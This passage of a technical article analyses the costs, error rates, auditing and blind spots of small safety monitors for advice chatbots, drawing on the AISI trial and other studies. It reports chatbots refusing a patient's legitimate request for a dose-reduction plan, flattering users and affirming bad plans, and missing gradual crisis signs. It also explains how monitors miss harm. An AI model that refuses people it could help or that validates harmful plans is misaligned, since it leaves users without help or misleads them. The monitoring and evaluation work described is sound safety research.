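| Gemma, 2B parameters, fine-tuned | 49 ms | $13.54 | 0.974 | 66.5% |

The word-based classifiers cost far less to run than Gemma and almost matched it on prompts from the same sources as the training data, but they missed nearly three-quarters of the attacks from new sources. Mamba's 97.5% is less impressive than it looks because only 100 of the 3,296 prompts in that test were harmless, and its published precision implies that it flagged about 41 of those 100.

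Word-based classifiers seem particularly unsuited to monitoring advice. They might learn to flag "stop taking", but they have little chance of detecting that a reply about chest pain should have mentioned an ambulance. Small language models are hard to substitute on hardware without a graphics card, where Mamba took 1.7 seconds per prompt.

The cost estimates come from a simple formula:

cost per million checks = hourly price of the machine × milliseconds per check / 3.6

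Majhi and colleagues' printed formula mistakenly divides by 3,600, which gives the cost per thousand, but most of their results match the correct formula. Their estimates are optimistic because they measured speed on a 32-core server and an A100 but used the prices of much smaller rented machines. The formula also assumes that the machine is never idle, and a small service would leave it idle most of the time.

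### When running a model becomes cheaper than an API

An operator who prompts a large model through a provider's interface (an API) pays for each token. One who rents a graphics card pays the same however little they use it. The number of checks a day at which the two cost the same is

break-even = daily cost of the card / (tokens per check × price per token)

Majhi and colleagues give Amazon's December 2025 price for a server with one graphics card as $1.006 an hour, or $24.14 a day. The card has 24 GB of memory, enough for an 8B model. Suppose each check by the large model uses 1,000 tokens, half for the rubric and half for the user's message and the reply. API prices vary widely, so $2 and $0.10 per million tokens serve as examples. At $2, a check costs $0.002, and the server breaks even at 24.14 / 0.002, or about 12,000 checks a day. At $0.10, it breaks even at about 241,000.

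The formula works only if one card can handle that many checks. A fine-tuned monitor doesn't need the rubric in its input, so each check takes about 500 input tokens. If a card can run four such checks a second and peak traffic is three times the average, it can check about 115,000 replies a day. At the lower API price, the card would reach capacity before the break-even point. Adding more cards wouldn't help, because each costs more than the API calls it replaces.

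Daily costs for a small and a large service would be:

| Monitor | 5,000 replies a day | 1,000,000 replies a day |
|---|---|---|
| Large model at $2 per million tokens | $10 | $2,000 |
| Large model at $0.10 per million tokens | $0.50 | $100 |
| Fine-tuned 8B model on rented cards | $24 (1 card) | $217 (9 cards) |

The small service should use the API at either price. For the large service, the fine-tuned model is cheaper only if the API costs more than about $0.22 per million tokens. Operators should repeat the calculation with current prices and their own measurements.

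The table leaves out some costs. A service that can't run without its monitor needs a spare card, which doubles the price for a small operator, and someone has to maintain the server. If a large model reasons before answering, providers usually charge for those tokens too. At $10 per million tokens, 300 tokens of reasoning would add $0.003 to a $0.002 check.

### Labels and regenerated replies

AISI's experts supplied at least 13,414 grades. Assuming each grade took three minutes and an expert cost $60 an hour, the grading would have cost about $40,000, not counting the advisers who wrote the rubrics.

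The labels cost $1.60 per reply when spread over the 25,000 or so replies in a trial like AISI's. For the large service in the example, the savings would cover the cost of the labels in about 23 days if the alternative were an API at $2 per million tokens. The small service would never recover the cost.

Training is cheap by comparison. *RealGuard* reports using 120 GPU-hours to train its 8B model with ten passes through about 125,000 examples, which comes to $480 at $4 per GPU-hour. AISI's dataset was about 20 times smaller.

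False alarms can cost more than the monitor itself, because the chatbot has to write a new version of each flagged reply. At a false alarm rate of 4% and AISI's base rate, the monitor flags about 4.1% of replies. The monitor also has to check the new versions. If it flags them at the same rate, the chatbot has to write about 42,600 extra replies per million.

If regenerating a reply requires the chatbot to read 2,000 tokens of conversation at $2 per million and write 300 tokens at $10 per million, it costs $0.007. For the large service, that adds up to about $298 a day, compared with $217 for its cards. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would reduce the $298 to about $41.

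### A two-stage monitor

An operator can combine the two approaches by screening every reply with the small model and rechecking only the flagged ones with a large model. The application blocks a reply if both models classify it as harmful.

Suppose the small model has AISI's 96% accuracy and the large one has GPT-4o's 93%, and each makes both kinds of error equally often. If harmful advice makes up 0.09% of a million replies, the calculation is:

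1. The small model flags 864 of the 900 harmful replies and 39,964 safe ones.
2. The large model confirms 93% of the 864, or 804.
3. It also wrongly confirms 7% of the 39,964, or 2,797.

Precision rises from 2% to 22%, but the catch rate falls from 96% to 89%, because a harmful reply is now blocked only if both models flag it. The large model reads only about 41,000 replies, which costs $82 at $0.002 each. It prevents most of the regenerations, which saves about $273.

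The second stage lets through 60 more harmful replies per million and prevents about 37,000 false alarms. It is worthwhile only if missing one harmful reply is less bad than raising about 615 false alarms.

This calculation assumes that the models make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely. Both read the same text and lack the same facts about the user, and a safe reply that sounds alarming may mislead both. The next table shows what happens if the large model repeats some of the small one's errors while its overall accuracy stays at 93%:

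| Small model's errors that the large one repeats | Harmful replies caught | Catch rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, as expected if errors are unrelated | 804 | 89% | 2,797 | 22% |
| 40% | 815 | 91% | 15,986 | 5% |
| All | 837 | 93% | 39,964 | 2% |

Shared errors slightly improve the catch rate, because more of the large model's misses are replies that the small model had already missed. But they remove most of the gain in precision. At 40%, the second stage is worthwhile only if one miss is less bad than about 490 false alarms. An operator who considers one miss as bad as 500 false alarms would therefore use the second stage if errors were unrelated, but not at 40%.

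An overlap of 40% is realistic. Majhi and colleagues found that 23% of the errors made by their support vector machine and Mamba overlapped, and concluded that the two fail on different inputs. If the 23% is a share of all prompts that either model got wrong, Mamba repeated about 39% of the support vector machine's mistakes. Each model was wrong on about 4% of prompts, so if their errors were unrelated, Mamba would have repeated only about 4% of those mistakes. Two language models could well share more errors than this pair, because these two work in very different ways. A builder should run both models on the same labelled replies and count the shared false alarms before paying for a second stage.

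Rechecking flagged replies can't catch harmful replies that the small model didn't flag. Majhi and colleagues tried a pipeline that could, called GuardChain, which uses a second classifier when the first one's score is uncertain. It looks for fixed text patterns, then runs LightGBM, and sends a prompt to Mamba only if LightGBM's score is between 0.35 and 0.65.

On familiar sources, only 1.9% of prompts reached Mamba, but F1 was 0.911, down from 0.968 for LightGBM alone. Almost all of the drop came from adding the text patterns, which decided about 18% of cases before either model ran. On new sources, LightGBM scored 72% of the attacks as harmless with high confidence, so Mamba never received them. Sending Mamba 20% of the prompts raised F1 from 0.435 to 0.573, still far below the 0.981 that Mamba scored alone.

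GuardChain cost about half as much as running Mamba on every new-source prompt, by the team's estimate, but it was slower, averaging 43 ms to Mamba's 24 ms. These figures come from an offline test on jailbreak prompts, so they don't show the overhead in a live advice service. In an advice monitor, the second stage can correct the first stage's mistakes only if the first stage gives them uncertain scores. A builder can check this by looking at the scores the small model gives to the harmful replies it misses.

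### When privacy decides

An operator that isn't allowed to send conversations to another company has to run the monitor itself, even if an API would be cheaper. For example, a hospital that runs its chatbot on its own servers may have to keep the monitor there too. An 8B model needs only one suitable GPU, so this is practical even for a small organisation.

A local monitor adds much less privacy if the chatbot itself runs through an API. In the AISI trial, GPT-4o's provider had to process the participants' messages and, in some conditions, their demographic details and questionnaire answers. Running Llama locally only avoided sharing that information with a second company.

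Privacy becomes a stronger reason to run the monitor in-house when it needs facts that the chatbot doesn't have. A monitor that checks advice against a patient's medical record could catch errors that can't be detected from the reply alone, but the operator may be unable to send that record to an outside provider. A two-stage monitor needs particular care if its second stage is an external API, because the flagged replies it sends out are likely to include some of the most sensitive conversations.

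## Running the monitor in a live chatbot

The AISI trial shows how often a monitor finds something in real conversations, but not how much it misses.

### What the trial found

After the study, Luettgau and colleagues reviewed the flagged replies by hand and concluded that 0.09% of GPT-4o's replies potentially contained harmful advice. Without the monitor, 22 of the 2,302 participants (0.96%) would have received at least one such reply. These totals include the control group, who talked about hobbies. If all 22 were among the 2,046 participants who discussed a personal problem, the share in that group would be 1.1%. Flags were no more common when the problem was severe or the stakes were high, but there were too few flags for this to be strong evidence.

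The paper defines the 0.09% in two ways. In the results section, it is the share of replies that reviewers found potentially harmful. In the discussion, it is the share that the monitor flagged, which is also how Pareto describes it. If the second definition is right, the monitor's false alarm rate in live use was below 0.1%, well below the 4% assumed in the earlier calculations. If the first is right, the monitor may have flagged many more replies that reviewers judged safe. Anyone using the trial to plan a service would need the number of flags and the number that reviewers confirmed.

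Neither account covers the misses. The paper and its supplement describe no review of the replies that the monitor passed, although AISI kept the chat logs and ran other automated graders on them. If reviewers confirmed the 0.09%, it is therefore a minimum. The true rate is 0.09% divided by the monitor's catch rate in live use, which is unknown. The table assumes that the monitor caught 22 harmful replies, the smallest number consistent with 22 affected participants:

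| Catch rate in live use | Harmful replies missed | True share of harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | About 1 | 0.094% |
| 80% | 5 or 6 | 0.11% |
| 50% | 22 | 0.18% |

The trial doesn't support the claim in Pareto's case study that "zero harmful messages were delivered". Even if the monitor caught 96% of harmful replies, the chance that at least one got through is about 60%. Luettgau and colleagues mention that no participant reported harmful or distressing content, which is some reassurance about blatant cases. But participants probably wouldn't have noticed if a reply failed to refer them to a doctor.

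### Safety instructions in the prompt

The trial also tested whether safety instructions made GPT-4o's advice less harmful. In half of the advice groups, GPT-4o had long instructions to give only evidence-based advice, check for contraindications, refer users to experts when necessary and direct them to services such as suicide helplines. In the other half, it had a "minimal" prompt.

Luettgau and colleagues found no clear difference in the rate of harmful advice. Their estimate (β = .22, 95% interval −.12 to .77) apparently leans toward more harmful advice with the long instructions. They conclude that prompting has limited impact on the safety of a model's advice. Pareto goes further and titles its case study *You Can't Prompt Your Way to Safety*.

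The evidence is too weak to support that title. If all 22 affected participants were in the advice groups, a simple test comparing the number affected under each prompt would find a statistically significant difference only if the split were at least 17 to 5. If the long instructions really halved the number of people affected, a split that uneven would occur only about one time in five. Pareto's article also reports 22 affected people for the minimal prompt and about 22 for the long one, but 22 is the total for the whole trial.

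Even the minimal prompt included safety instructions. It described GPT-4o as an expert in therapeutic skills and medical science and told it to keep the user safe, so the trial compared short instructions with long ones. The statistical analysis counted the monitor's flags, so any false alarms would have made a real difference harder to detect.

The paper also contradicts itself about which of two statistical models scored better. In one model, every condition had the same rate of harmful advice, and in the other, the rates could differ. The team compared them using WAIC, a score that rewards a close fit to the data and penalises complexity. Lower scores are better, and the two scores were 146.47 and 154.61. The results section gives the lower score for the model with equal rates, but the methods section gives it for the model with different rates. If the methods section is correct, the conditions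 may have differed in some way, even though none of the individual comparisons was clear.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harmful replies from 0.09% to 0.045%, an operator would need about 52,000 replies with each prompt, assuming that replies are independent and graders find all the harmful ones. The operator could generate these with simulated users, without putting anyone at risk. In the meantime, operators have little reason to leave out safety instructions, since they cost almost nothing and the monitor works the same with them.

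### How much harm remains after regeneration

When the monitor flags a reply and the chatbot writes a new one, the monitor has to check that too. Let *p* be the base rate of harmful replies, *m* the share of harmful replies that the monitor misses and *f* its false alarm rate. A draft reaches the user in one of two ways:

- It is harmful and the monitor misses it, with probability *pm*.
- It is safe and the monitor passes it, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*).

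The application discards every other draft and tries again. If each draft is independent of the last, the share of displayed replies that are harmful is

*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

With a base rate of 0.09% and both error rates at 4%, the calculation is:

1. Harmful drafts that pass: 0.0009 × 0.04 = 0.000036.
2. Safe drafts that pass: 0.9991 × 0.96 = 0.959136.
3. Harmful share of what users see: 0.000036 / 0.959172 = 0.0000375.

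With the monitor, the chatbot displays about 38 harmful replies per million, compared with 900 without it. The chatbot writes 1 / 0.959172 drafts for each displayed reply, about 4% more than it would without the monitor. Of the 38 harmful replies, 36 are first drafts that the monitor missed, and the rest come from regeneration. Doubling the miss rate would raise the total to 75, while doubling the false alarm rate would raise it only to 39.

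### Why the second draft may be no safer

Drafts in the same conversation are unlikely to be independent, because the chatbot is answering the same message with the same history and gaps in its knowledge. If it recommended a dangerous dose because it learned the wrong safe dose, it may well do so again.

In every row of the table, 900 of a million first drafts are harmful and the monitor's error rates are 4%, but the harmful drafts are concentrated in fewer turns with each row. A turn is one user message and the reply to it.

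| Where the harmful drafts come from | Harmful replies shown, no retry limit | Harmful replies shown, three drafts at most | Fallback messages, three drafts at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every turn, with a 0.09% chance each | 38 | 38 | 68 |
| 1,800 turns, with a 50% chance each | 72 | 63 | 289 |
| 1,000 turns, with a 90% chance each | 273 | 94 | 718 |
| 900 turns, with a 100% chance each | 900 | 104 | 860 |

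In the last row, the chatbot can't produce a safe answer to 900 of the messages. Without a limit on the number of drafts, the application keeps requesting new ones until the monitor fails to recognise one as harmful, which takes 25 drafts on average. All 900 users eventually see a harmful reply.

The monitor's errors may also be concentrated in certain conversations. Suppose half of the possible answers to a question about stopping medication are harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of the safe ones because of their subject but misses 30% of the harmful ones because they are subtle. By the same formula, 75% of the displayed replies would be harmful, compared with 50% without a monitor. Regeneration helps only where the monitor passes a larger share of safe replies than of harmful ones.

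Operators can check for this problem by using their logs to measure how often the monitor flags second drafts. If the drafts are independent and the error rates above hold, it should flag about 4% of them, the same share as for first drafts. If it flags 40%, either the second drafts are repeating the first drafts' faults or the monitor is repeating its false alarms, and reviewing a sample will show which. Luettgau and colleagues don't report how many second drafts their monitor flagged.

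### Retry limits and fallback messages

An application therefore needs a maximum number of drafts and something to show the user when it reaches that limit. Luettgau and colleagues mention neither, but the medical chatbot described earlier stops after three attempts. A low limit also keeps the wait short, since each new draft can take several seconds.

The safest policy would be to show a fixed message after the first flag. In all four rows of the table, users would then see only the 36 harmful replies that the monitor missed. But about 41,000 users per million turns would get no answer, nearly all of them because of false alarms. With a limit of two drafts, at least 1,600 would see the fixed message, and more if false alarms recur in the same conversation. A two-draft limit seems a reasonable starting point if the monitor's false alarm rate is near 4%. If the rate is 0.1%, the chatbot could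 show the fixed message after the first flag.

The second draft is more likely to pass if the application tells the chatbot that a reviewer was concerned about the first draft, asks for a more cautious answer or uses a different model. The application should then remove the rejected draft from the conversation history so that the chatbot doesn't build on it in later turns.

Experts should write the fallback message, because refusing to answer can also do harm. A user who describes chest pain and gets "I can't help with that" may conclude that the problem isn't urgent. It would be better to tell the user that the chatbot can't give a reliable answer and explain where to get help, including in an emergency. Experts will probably need to write different versions for health, careers and relationships.

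### Checking the reply while it streams

A streaming monitor avoids the wait for a complete reply, but it has to judge unfinished text.

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built a monitor from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They collected more than 43,000 labelled responses and had a language model label each sentence as harmful or harmless. They kept about 29,000 whose sentence labels agreed with the label for the whole response. They then labelled nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful. The monitor learns to score each token using only the prompt and the text so far.

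During training, a second scorer judges the response as a whole, and an extra term in the loss makes the two agree. If *c*<sub>whole</sub> is the whole-response score and *c*<sub>max</sub> is the highest token score, the term is

*L*<sub>logic</sub> = −ln(1 − *c*<sub>whole</sub> + *c*<sub>whole</sub> × *c*<sub>max</sub>)

Suppose the second scorer gives a response a 0.9 probability of harm. The term is 1.27 if no token scores above 0.2, but 0.09 if one token reaches 0.9. The token scorer therefore has to give at least one token a high score in any response that is harmful overall. In live use, the team drops the second scorer and stops the reply once *k* tokens have scored above a threshold, with *k* = 4 for all three sizes.

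The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter models show why a streaming monitor needs its own training:

| Monitor | Harmful responses caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, reading the whole response | 98.3% | 1.9% |
| The same classifier, reading the response as it grows | 98.7% | 20.8% |
| Streaming monitor | 98.0% | 2.1% |

The ordinary classifier, trained on complete responses, raised false alarms on unfinished ones. The streaming monitor nearly matched the classifier's performance on complete responses after reading, on average, the first 18% of a harmful response. It stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10%. Operators can adjust its caution through *k*. Raising *k* increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowered the catch rate from about 0.99 to 0.91.

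These figures give little evidence of how well the monitor would catch harmful advice. Of the 12,837 harmful responses in the dataset, all but 160 answer a harmful prompt, so the monitor could learn a great deal from the prompt alone, but people asking for advice usually send harmless messages. The harmful responses average about 416 words, so a user could have read about 75 words by the time the monitor reached the 18% mark.

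Labelling individual words makes even less sense when advice is harmful because of what it leaves out. *NExT-Guard* (2026) argues that labelling tokens on a large scale is impractical in law and medicine because the boundary between safe and unsafe is so subtle. It proposes a streaming monitor that needs no such labels.

Another approach is to predict how the reply will end. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter monitor trained this way had an F1 of 81.9 on streaming replies, a small gain over the 80.4 for a version of Qwen3Guard. According to *FreoStream* (2026), streaming monitors tend to block sensitive but harmless content because they can't see the rest of the reply. These false alarms are more disruptive than in a system that holds replies back, because the user sees the answer break off.

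As a compromise, the monitor in *SentGuard* (2026) checks each sentence as the chatbot completes it, and the application releases only sentences that have passed. The user starts reading sooner, and the monitor never has to assess half a sentence. But its decision on a sentence still can't account for a missing warning that a later sentence might supply.

Checking the whole reply before showing it is the better default for advice. An operator who can't accept the delay could show each sentence once it passes a check, then run the full monitor on the finished reply. The application can then add a missing referral below the text, but it can't take back a dangerous instruction the user has already read.

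### When the monitor stops working

If the monitor crashes or takes too long, the application can either withhold replies (failing closed) or show them unchecked (failing open). With the figures used above, failing open for 1% of replies would raise harmful replies from 38 to about 46 per million. An outage affecting 4.3% of replies, or about 31 hours a month at steady traffic, would double the original 38. Failing closed for 1% of replies would leave 10,000 users per million without an answer.

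If the monitor goes down, a chatbot for medical or mental health advice should normally fail closed and show a fallback message. A careers chatbot might reasonably fail open for a few minutes, sending replies unchecked. Running a second copy of the monitor makes outages less frequent, and a prompted large model can fill in if the operator is allowed to send it the conversations. The large model needs its own threshold and its own test. Luettgau and colleagues don't describe what their application would have done in an outage.

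Silent failures are more dangerous than crashes. A software update might change the input template so that the monitor passes everything. A thousand replies without a flag would be an obvious warning if the monitor normally flags 4% of replies, but if it normally flags 0.09%, this would happen about 40% of the time even when the monitor is working. An operator can find such faults sooner by regularly sending the monitor a few replies that it is known to flag, and raising an alert if it passes one. These test replies should follow the same path as real ones but never reach a user.

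### Auditing the replies that passed

The only direct way to measure misses in live use is to have experts read replies that the monitor didn't flag. If a share *r* of these replies is harmful, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no harmful replies is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the experts find none, setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on *r* of roughly 3/*n*, the same rule as for false alarms.

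To show with 95% confidence that no more than 1 in 10,000 unflagged replies is harmful, reviewers would have to read 30,000 of them and find none harmful. At three minutes per reply and $60 an hour, that would cost $90,000. If AISI had reviewed 3,000 unflagged replies and found none harmful, it could have shown with the same confidence only that no more than 1 in 1,000 is harmful. If GPT-4o wrote 24,400 replies, the monitor could still have missed up to about 24 harmful ones, more than the 22 it is assumed to have caught.

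Even a good monitor can fail the larger audit. With a base rate of 0.09% and error rates of 4%, about 1 in 27,000 unflagged replies is harmful, so a sample of 30,000 has about a two-thirds chance of containing at least one. If reviewers find exactly one, the upper limit on the harmful rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, and they need around 47,000 reviews to keep it below 1 in 10,000.

Reviewers can find missed harmful replies with less work by concentrating on replies that scored just below the threshold, where misses often fall. Suppose the monitor passes 959,000 of a million replies, and 36 of those it passes are harmful. If 30 of the 36 are among the 10,000 highest-scoring passed replies, a random sample of 3,000 from those 10,000 would contain about nine harmful replies. A random sample of 3,000 from all 959,000 would probably contain none.

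The operator can also use these scores to set a limit on the total:

1. A rate of 1 in 10,000 allows about 96 misses among the 959,000 replies.
2. If five-sixths of all misses are in the top 10,000, that group can contain at most 80, or 0.8%.
3. Showing that its rate is below 0.8% takes 3 / 0.008, or 375 reviews with no harmful replies.

The reduction from 30,000 reviews to 375 depends entirely on the assumption that five-sixths of the misses have high scores. An operator can estimate this share from labelled harmful replies that the monitor missed, but live replies may differ from these. If the monitor never learned to detect missing referrals, it may give very low scores to replies that lack them. The operator should therefore use some of the reviews to check a random sample of low-scoring replies. Even one or two harmful replies in that sample would show that the assumption is wrong.

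When an audit covers several score ranges, the operator has to weight the results. The operator estimates the misses in each range by multiplying the share of reviewed replies that were harmful by the number of unflagged replies in that range, then adds these estimates to get the total. Pooling the reviews without weighting them would exaggerate the miss rate, because the sample over-represents high-scoring replies.

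A large model can read a much bigger random sample and pass anything suspicious to the experts. Checking 30,000 replies at $0.002 each would cost $60. But if the large model catches only 80% of the harmful replies that the small one missed, the operator has to divide the number found by 0.8 to estimate how many the sample contains. The operator has to measure this catch rate on harmful replies that the small model missed, since those are probably harder to catch than average.

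Reviewers should see the whole conversation, and the sample should mix flagged and unflagged replies without showing which is which, because someone who knows that the monitor flagged a reply may be quicker to call it harmful. At least two experts should grade each reply independently, because AISI's experts often disagreed. The unflagged replies they judge harmful are also the most useful additions to the next training set, since they are real chatbot mistakes that the monitor missed.

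## Deciding whether a small monitor is enough

An audit can estimate how many harmful replies reach users, but the operator still has to decide whether that number is acceptable. Four questions settle most cases:

- How many harmful replies per million may remain?
- How bad could the worst missed reply be?
- Do the training data match the service's users, topics and language?
- Who acts on a flag, and how quickly?

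The catch rate a monitor needs depends on how much remaining harm the operator will accept. With AISI's base rate of 0.09% and a false alarm rate of 4%, a limit of 10 harmful replies per million requires a catch rate of about 98.9%. AISI's two-class test had 220 harmful examples. Even if a monitor caught all of them, the test would show with 95% confidence only that it misses less than about 1.4% of harmful replies, or 13 per million. An operator with a limit below that would need a larger test.

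Counting harmful replies gives each one the same weight, even though some are much more dangerous than others. A user can withdraw a badly worded job application, but someone who suddenly stops taking a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative) may have a seizure. If a single miss could kill someone, the operator needs a second safeguard that doesn't share the monitor's weaknesses.

AISI's examples cover questions from adults on 88 topics. A service for teenagers, or in another language, would start with a monitor that hasn't been tested on its users. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study in which simulated users hinted at suicide through cultural references, such as buying charcoal or planning a visit to Aokigahara, a forest in Japan. GPT-4o referred to the risk in 8.3% of its responses and GPT-5 in 41.7%. A small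 monitor not trained on such hints is unlikely to do better.

Human review of flags can take more staff than the operator expects. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where several of them work. In a random sample of 600, a language model flagged 11 conversations for suicide or self-harm, and clinicians confirmed six. At that rate, a service with 10,000 conversations a day would get about 180 flags a day, which would take about nine hours to review at three minutes each. Someone would also have to be on duty at night, because a user in crisis can't wait until morning.

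### What the AISI trial covers

The AISI trial is good evidence for services that resemble its setup. Each participant had a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about one topic. The participants were UK adults fluent in English, recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform. They were broadly representative of the UK population, not a group of patients. Luettgau and colleagues note that most participants raised relatively low-stakes issues and that the advice was almost certainly mostly non-technical. The 0.09% base rate is therefore a poor guide for services whose users return every night for months or ask about drug doses.

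AISI told participants to treat the advice with caution, but most followed it anyway. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those in the advice groups reported following it, compared with 59.5% in the control group. Among participants who rated their problem as very severe, 62% did. The rate was above 60% for high-stakes advice, which language-model graders identified by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the suggested action was. Participants' ratings of how safe the advice was did not predict whether they followed it.

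These figures are self-reported, and almost all the advice was safe, so the trial can't show how many people would follow harmful advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites some evidence that people resist bad advice, from an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with poor justifications. But a chatbot can justify a harmful suggestion as fluently as a good one. In the earlier example, 38 harmful replies per million got past the monitor. If users acted on 60% of them, about 23 would lead to harmful actions, so an operator shouldn't count on users' caution to make up for a weak monitor.

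### Harm that builds up over many turns

A monitor that checks one reply at a time can't detect a problem that no single reply contains. Peart and colleagues tested how chatbots themselves handle such cases. With three mental health support workers, they wrote a 21-turn conversation in which a user asks for everyday help and mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse in passing. One sign of depression was "sorry slow, not sleeping well". The team put all five signs in the last message or spread them across the conversation, then checked whether the last reply met the support workers' standard:

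| Chatbot | Met the standard, signs in one message | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |

The support workers barely lowered their expectations when the signs were spread out. The chatbots ran without system prompts or separate safety filters, and a language model graded the replies, so a finished product might do better. But a monitor that checks one reply at a time would face the same difficulty, because the last message contains one mild sign, the reply helps with an everyday task, and the pair doesn't look harmful.

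Other tests also suggest that chatbots fail most often before a crisis becomes explicit. *TherapyProbe* (2026) reports that three chatbots passed tests with direct statements about suicide but failed when simulated users disclosed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), 54.8% of harmful responses came in the early stages of a crisis, when users only hinted at their distress.

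Reading the whole conversation helps, and a small model can do it. In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers with 4 and 8 billion parameters to judge each user message along with the conversation before it. They tested the classifiers on 1,134 messages from psychologists who played patients. The best AUC was 0.982, and when set to catch a high share of unsafe messages, the classifiers raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose guard models. Only about 42 of the messages were unsafe, so the estimate is rough.

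Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, added a reasoning model that rechecks the classifier's flags. Both teams work mainly at Sword Health, which develops such systems. Together, the two stages caught 92% of the simulated conversations that psychologists considered risky, but they also flagged 15% of the safe ones. Performance did not clearly fall in longer conversations. If 1% of conversations were risky, as in the random sample from Ash, only about 6% of flags would be correct.

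At that precision, human reviewers would get too many false alarms. But when the monitor flags a risk, the system doesn't alert a human; it updates the chatbot's instructions with guidance on handling the risk. With this guidance, the estimated share of GPT-5-chat's responses that psychologists considered a proper escalation rose from 63% to 89%.

To find out whether a monitor is missing gradual harm, experts need to read complete conversations in which it flagged nothing. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) lists some signs to look for, such as a chatbot that guarantees there is no risk, takes over a professional's role or hints that the user needs only it. Akbulut and colleagues found a problem of this kind while inspecting pilot conversations. Their model was making the conversations more emotional, so they changed its instructions. If reviewers regularly find gradual harm that the monitor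 missed, the operator should add a check that reads the conversation so far, perhaps every few turns.

### Advice that is missing

Omissions may be the most common medical errors chatbots make. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) cites a study of 31 language models on 100 real specialist consultations, in which omissions made up 76.6% of the errors.

Harmful omissions are also easy for a grader to overlook. Gringras, a physician, had two language models score replies to 60 clinical scenarios. One followed a detailed review protocol and found harm by omission in 551 replies. The other gave 477 of those a score of zero. Two physicians who used the second model's rubric agreed with that model about as well as they agreed with each other, so Gringras blames the rubric, which limited the harm score of any refusal that pointed the user to practical help. A monitor of any size trained on labels from such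 a rubric would learn to pass the same omissions.

Blocking a reply can even cause an omission. In one scenario, a patient has taken the benzodiazepine alprazolam for three years, has ten days of pills left and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose in all five graded replies, but provided one each time a psychiatrist asked about the same case. A monitor that flagged all dosing advice would enforce the refusal. The patient still wouldn't be safe, because running out of pills could cause a seizure. A ten-day schedule wouldn't be safe either, because it is too short for withdrawal. The patient needs someone who can prescribe, and neither a refusal nor a regenerated reply can provide that.

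A builder can test for this weakness by taking good replies, deleting the referral or warning, and checking whether the monitor's score rises. If the score hardly changes, the builder can add pairs of original and edited replies to the training data or use explicit rules to check for missing referrals.

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, tried the second approach with two clinicians. Llama-3.3-70B answered narrow factual questions about each exchange, and a program then applied their rules. One rule is that a reply to a user in crisis must include a crisis resource. When the same model had to apply the rules itself, it flagged 55 of 65 replies as needing a crisis resource when they already contained one. When asked only whether a resource was present, it found one in 54 of those 55. But the rules had a false alarm rate of 48.1% for crises,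 compared with 28.4% for the model alone, partly because they treated every uncertain case as a crisis. False alarms matter less if a flag only adds a referral to the reply instead of blocking it.

### Flattery that confirms a bad plan

A reply can do harm without giving any advice. If a user plans to lend his savings to a friend's failing business, "You clearly know what's right for you" may be enough to convince him to go ahead. The reply looks harmless on its own, so the monitor's input needs to include at least the message that describes the plan.

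Peart and colleagues cite research in which 11 widely used models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In an exploratory analysis of the AISI trial, participants were more likely to follow advice when the chatbot flattered them more, but the overall measure of sycophancy showed no clear link to following advice. *TherapyProbe* reports that the most common failure in its tests was a "validation spiral", in which a chatbot keeps reflecting the user's feelings without offering another way to see the situation.

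To test whether a monitor catches harmful agreement, experts can write a set of clearly bad plans and collect replies that encourage each plan and replies that question it. A monitor that gives both kinds of reply similar scores needs more training examples of harmful agreement. If users tend to describe their plans several turns before the chatbot endorses them, a larger model should read whole conversations, flagged or not, and look specifically for this problem.

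### Facts from earlier conversations

Some replies are dangerous only because of something the user disclosed earlier, like the exercise plan for the ChatGPT user with a history of intestinal surgery. In a mental health example from Stamatis and colleagues, an Ash user explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier that screens for suicide and self-harm did not flag the messages.

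Among the conversations that a language model picked out as possible cases, the classifier had flagged 456 and missed 80 that clinicians confirmed were about suicide or self-harm. Even if all 456 were genuine, it caught only 85% of the cases in the audit. The chatbot, Ash, offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed conversations, so it usually provided a second layer of protection when the classifier failed.

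Operators can measure how much a user's history matters by having experts grade the same replies twice, first without that history and then with it. If many grades change, the monitor should receive the same information as the chatbot. In one condition of their five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues gave the chatbot a running summary of earlier conversations. An application could pass the same summary to the monitor, but the builder would have to train and test the monitor on inputs that include such summaries.

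### A new chatbot model

An unchanged monitor can become less accurate if the operator replaces the chatbot. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), teachers, counsellors and others with experience of giving advice rated replies to Reddit posts about self-discipline. GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. A monitor trained to detect GPT-4o's flattery might find less of it in GPT-5's replies and miss the ways in which they were worse.

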